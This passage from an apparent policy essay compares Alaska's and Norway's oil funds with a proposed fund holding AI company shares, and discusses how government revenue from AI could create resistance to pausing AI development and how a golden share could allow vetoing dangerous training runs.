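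People who receive payments also defend them. In 1999, when low oil prices had left Alaska short of money, 83% of its voters rejected using some of the oil fund's earnings to balance the state budget.

Irwin and colleagues draw a broader lesson from oil states that governments stop looking after citizens whose work they don't need. They overstate the case when they say most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a better guide to what a government can do about the conflict. In 1972 it separated its state oil company from the agency that regulated drilling, and successive governments have kept the waters around the Lofoten islands closed to drilling, although Norway remains a large oil producer.

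The conflict of interest depends on how much the government relies on revenue from the industry. A 3% tax on model revenue would currently supply less than a thousandth of federal income, too little to make a finance ministry oppose a pause in AI development. A tax that had replaced much of payroll tax revenue could give the ministry a reason to oppose one, even if the government owned no shares.

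Norway's and Alaska's oil funds invest in many industries around the world, so their value doesn't depend on new oil wells. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies. If it gradually exchanged its AI shares for shares in other industries, it would have less to lose from a pause in AI development, but it would also give up its votes in AI companies. The government could instead hold a golden share in each developer, which would give it a veto but no income. It could then block a dangerous training run without reducing anyone's yearly payment.
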